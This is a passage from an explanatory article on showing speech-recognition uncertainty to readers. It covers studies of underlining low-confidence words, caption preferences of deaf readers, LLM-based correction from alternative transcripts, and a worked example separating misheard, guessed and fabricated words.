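Only the improvement in the middle row was statistically significant. The drop in the last row could be due to chance (p = 0.085), although Vertanen and Kristensson consider it plausible that people stopped checking words that weren't underlined. Participants took an average of 9.7 seconds per passage with underlining and 9.0 without it, but this difference was not significant.

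If both effects are real, a reader finds 11 more of every 100 underlined errors and 11 fewer of every 100 errors that are not underlined. The gains and losses then cancel out when half of all errors are underlined, which is a recall of 0.5. Most of the nine recognisers in the later test had a recall between 0.4 and 0.6, so on these figures their marks would make little difference overall.

The effect on fabricated words could be worse. If Whisper writes "thank you" over silence with a confidence of 0.95, the phrase gets no mark, and the chance that a reader catches it might fall from 82% to 71%. The participants had also just spoken the passages, so they knew what the transcripts should contain. Someone reading a transcript of other people's conversation doesn't know what was said and depends more on the marks.

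Kuhn and colleagues tested underlining with 36 native German speakers, who each corrected three Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings. One transcript had no underlines, one had wavy red underlines under about 4% of the words, and one had them under 13% to 21%. The corrections lowered the WER by an average of 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, and the differences were not significant.

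The sparse marks did direct attention, since the odds that somebody edited a word were 2.6 times as high if it had one. The dense marks had no clear effect on which words people edited. On a scale from 1 (very irritating) to 7 (very helpful), participants gave the sparse marks 4.1 and the dense marks 3.3. Sixteen of them commented on the marks: ten found them irritating, and seven said they ignored them after a while. Eighteen people preferred the sparse marks, 16 preferred none and 4 preferred the dense marks. (These figures add up to more than 36, so some people may have named two.)

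Participants had to correct each transcript in one pass without replaying the audio, so they couldn't use the marks to find and replay doubtful words, which may be the best use of marks. Kuhn and colleagues expect marks to be ineffective for slower editing too, but they didn't test this.

Evidence from earlier studies is thin. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2006 study of voicemail transcripts by Burke, Amento and Isenhour as evidence that highlighting can slightly improve corrections, but Vertanen and Kristensson say that study never tested highlighting as a separate factor. They also mention a 2001 experiment by Suhm, Myers and Waibel in which highlighting did not make correction faster. The recogniser in that experiment got about a quarter of the words wrong, and Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that there were so many marks that people ignored them and checked every word.

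### Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers

Deaf readers usually can't check a marked word by replaying it, but in a conversation they can ask the speaker to repeat it. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied captions for one-on-one meetings with hearing people. They compared several ways of displaying word confidence in two studies, with 21 and 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, and asked which the participants preferred.

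Kuhn and colleagues report that some participants preferred captions without marks after trying them. In both their study and another caption study, they found that people liked the idea at first but then found the marks not very useful or even distracting. Readers of live captions have little attention to spare because they also have to watch the speaker and keep up with new text. These preferences don't show whether marks would have prevented misunderstandings. To find out, researchers would have to test what readers believed the speaker had said.

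Some designers highlight words that are probably correct, so that readers can concentrate on them. Kuhn and colleagues summarise mixed results. One study found better comprehension and more confidence among readers, but others found no significant benefit from coloured text. Readers preferred underlining or bold type, and liked to see about 5% to 15% of the words highlighted as important. This design makes confident guesses more prominent, so a "fifteen" guessed with a confidence of 0.9 could appear in bold as a word to rely on.

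### Language models that read the alternatives

A developer can also give the ranked alternatives to a large language model and ask it for a corrected transcript. In this approach, called generative error correction, the model writes a new transcript, whereas older rescoring methods could only pick one from the N-best list. *HyPoradise* (2023) introduced a public benchmark for this, with three correction methods for different amounts of training data. It contains more than 332,000 lists, each paired with the correct transcript. To make each list, the researchers used Whisper to produce up to 50 candidates for a recording, removed duplicates and kept the five most probable.

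HyPoradise reports that language models trained on these lists could achieve a lower WER than the best transcript in each list, which no method that only picks from the list can do. A model can do this by combining correct parts of different transcripts or by writing a word that none of them contains.

In the example from Mangu and colleagues, none of the ten candidates for "I'm doing fine" contained "I'm". A language model could easily work out the right sentence from such a list, but it would probably write the same words if the speaker had said "by doing fine" as part of a longer sentence. The model's "I'm" would be a guess from the wording alone, and no recogniser would have scored it against the sound.

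A corrector can also remove signs of a recognition error. A strange spelling such as "Lodea" for "Lottia" can make the reader suspect a mistake. A corrector might replace it with a wrong but familiar name that fits the sentence, and the reader would have no reason to doubt it.

A list of five whole transcripts may also leave out useful alternatives. A sentence with three doubtful words and two options for each has eight possible versions, and some of the five places may go to differences such as "rainforest" and "rain forest". A confusion network avoids this by listing the options for each word separately.

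Giving the corrector the posterior of each alternative makes the prior count twice. In an earlier example, the sound favoured "fifty" 4 to 1 and the prior favoured "fifteen" 9 to 1, so the recogniser favoured "fifteen" 9 to 4, a posterior of 0.69. If the corrector treats these odds as evidence from the recording and multiplies them by its own prior, also 9 to 1 for "fifteen", the odds become 81 to 4 and the confidence in "fifteen" rises to 0.95 without any new information. If the corrector received only the acoustic odds of 4 to 1 for "fifty", it would arrive at 9 to 4 again.

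Developers could therefore give the corrector an acoustic score for each alternative, with the recogniser's prior removed. But end-to-end recognisers don't produce such a score, and subtracting the internal language model gives only a rough estimate. *Listen Again and Choose the Right Answer* (2024) gives the corrector the original speech along with the alternative transcripts and has it fill in blanks where they differ. The corrector can then check its choice against the audio, but its own language prior can still override the audio, as in other speech LLMs.

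Whichever method they use, developers could keep the original list of alternatives and mark every word in the corrected text that appears in none of them. They could also run the corrected text through the recogniser with teacher forcing to measure how probable the new words are given the audio. That probability would again be a posterior, but a very low value would show that the correction has little support from the recogniser.

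### One sentence in four formats

Suppose a caller says "The journey to Leith takes fifteen minutes" and then stays silent. A lorry passes during "fifteen". The recogniser writes "The journey to Leeds takes fifteen minutes, thank you." "Leeds" is a mishearing, "fifteen" is a correct guess, and "thank you" is a fabrication. The probabilities below are invented, and "thank you" counts as one item.

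| Word | Probability with its own audio | Probability with that audio silenced | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leeds" | 0.75 | 0.10 | × 27 |
| "fifteen" | 0.90 | 0.90 | × 1 |
| "minutes" | 0.99 | 0.90 | × 11 |
| "thank you" | 0.90 | 0.90 | × 1 |

The transcript could show these words in four ways. The bracketed version marks words with a confidence below 0.8. The last version shows each word's confidence and how much the word's own audio changed its odds. This two-part mark is an illustration, not an existing standard.

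| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain text | The journey to Leeds takes fifteen minutes, thank you. |
| Bracketed tag | The journey to [Leeds?] takes fifteen minutes, thank you. |
| Ranked alternatives | The journey to Leeds 0.75 / Leith 0.20 takes fifteen 0.90 / fifty 0.10 minutes, thank you 0.90 / thanks 0.10. |
| Two-part mark | The journey to Leeds (0.75, × 27) takes fifteen (0.90, × 1) minutes (0.99, × 11), thank you (0.90, × 1). |

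Plain text doesn't mark any of the three words, and the tag marks only the misheard one, because the two guessed words have high confidence. Lowering the recogniser's error rate wouldn't necessarily change this, since a better language prior could raise the confidence of both guesses.

The ranked alternatives help most with the mishearing because they include the right word. A reader who knows the area can see that "Leith" makes more sense. For the number, the list shows that "fifty" is possible, but 0.90 and 0.10 could equally come from a fairly clear recording. For the fabrication, the list contains only two ways of thanking somebody.

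The two-part mark flags both the guess and the fabrication, because the audio added nothing to either. The mark looks the same for both, but a reader who replays the audio will hear a lorry at the guess and silence at the fabrication. The mark also separates "fifteen" from "minutes", which was easy to predict but clearly spoken.

The mark is misleading for "Leeds". The audio made the word much more probable by ruling out London, York and most other destinations, but it did not favour "Leeds" over "Leith". Suppose "Leith" had a probability of 0.02 with the word silenced, so "Leeds" was ahead 5 to 1. With the sound, "Leeds" had 0.75 and "Leith" 0.20, which reduced the lead to 3.75 to 1. The sound therefore slightly favoured "Leith", by 4 to 3. To show this, the mark would have to compare the word with its most probable alternative as well as with all the others, so it works best with a list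 of alternatives.

Two numbers after every word would make a transcript hard to read, and participants in the German study found dense underlining irritating. A practical display might hide the numbers and mark only important words, such as doses, dates and names, when the audio contributed little to recognizing them. None of the studies above tested such a display on readers.

### When "nothing was said" is missing

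The alternatives a recogniser lists can all come from the same prior. If a call ends in silence, the list may contain only "thank you", "thanks" and "thank you very much". Because these phrases are so similar, the reader can become more certain that the caller thanked somebody, although nothing in the sound supports any of them. Asking for ten alternatives instead of two would only add more phrases of the same kind.

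Ranked alternatives can leave out the possibility that nobody spoke. Vertanen and Kristensson's confusion networks included it as an empty word, which let their program underline places where a word might have been omitted. The empty word can also be listed as an alternative to a word that the recogniser did write. Microsoft's service can return an empty result if it recognises no speech, but that result applies to a whole phrase, so it doesn't help with two invented words at the end of a real sentence.

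A separate speech detector could supply the missing probability. Suppose the recogniser's 0.90 for "thank you" and 0.10 for "thanks" are their shares if somebody spoke, and the detector gives a probability of 0.9 that nobody did. Multiplying each share by the remaining 0.1 gives a complete list:

| Alternative | Without "nothing was said" | With "nothing was said" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing was said | not listed | 0.90 |
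| "thank you" | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| "thanks" | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The calculation depends on the detector. If the caller says "thank you" very quietly and the detector misses it, the list will wrongly put silence first. But the reader will still see "thank you" as the second option, whereas if a detector removed the audio before transcription, the reader wouldn't see the words at all.

Adding silence to the list of alternatives doesn't help with the number obscured by the lorry's noise, because somebody did speak there. The list for that word needs an entry for unclear speech, which the service formats described above don't include.
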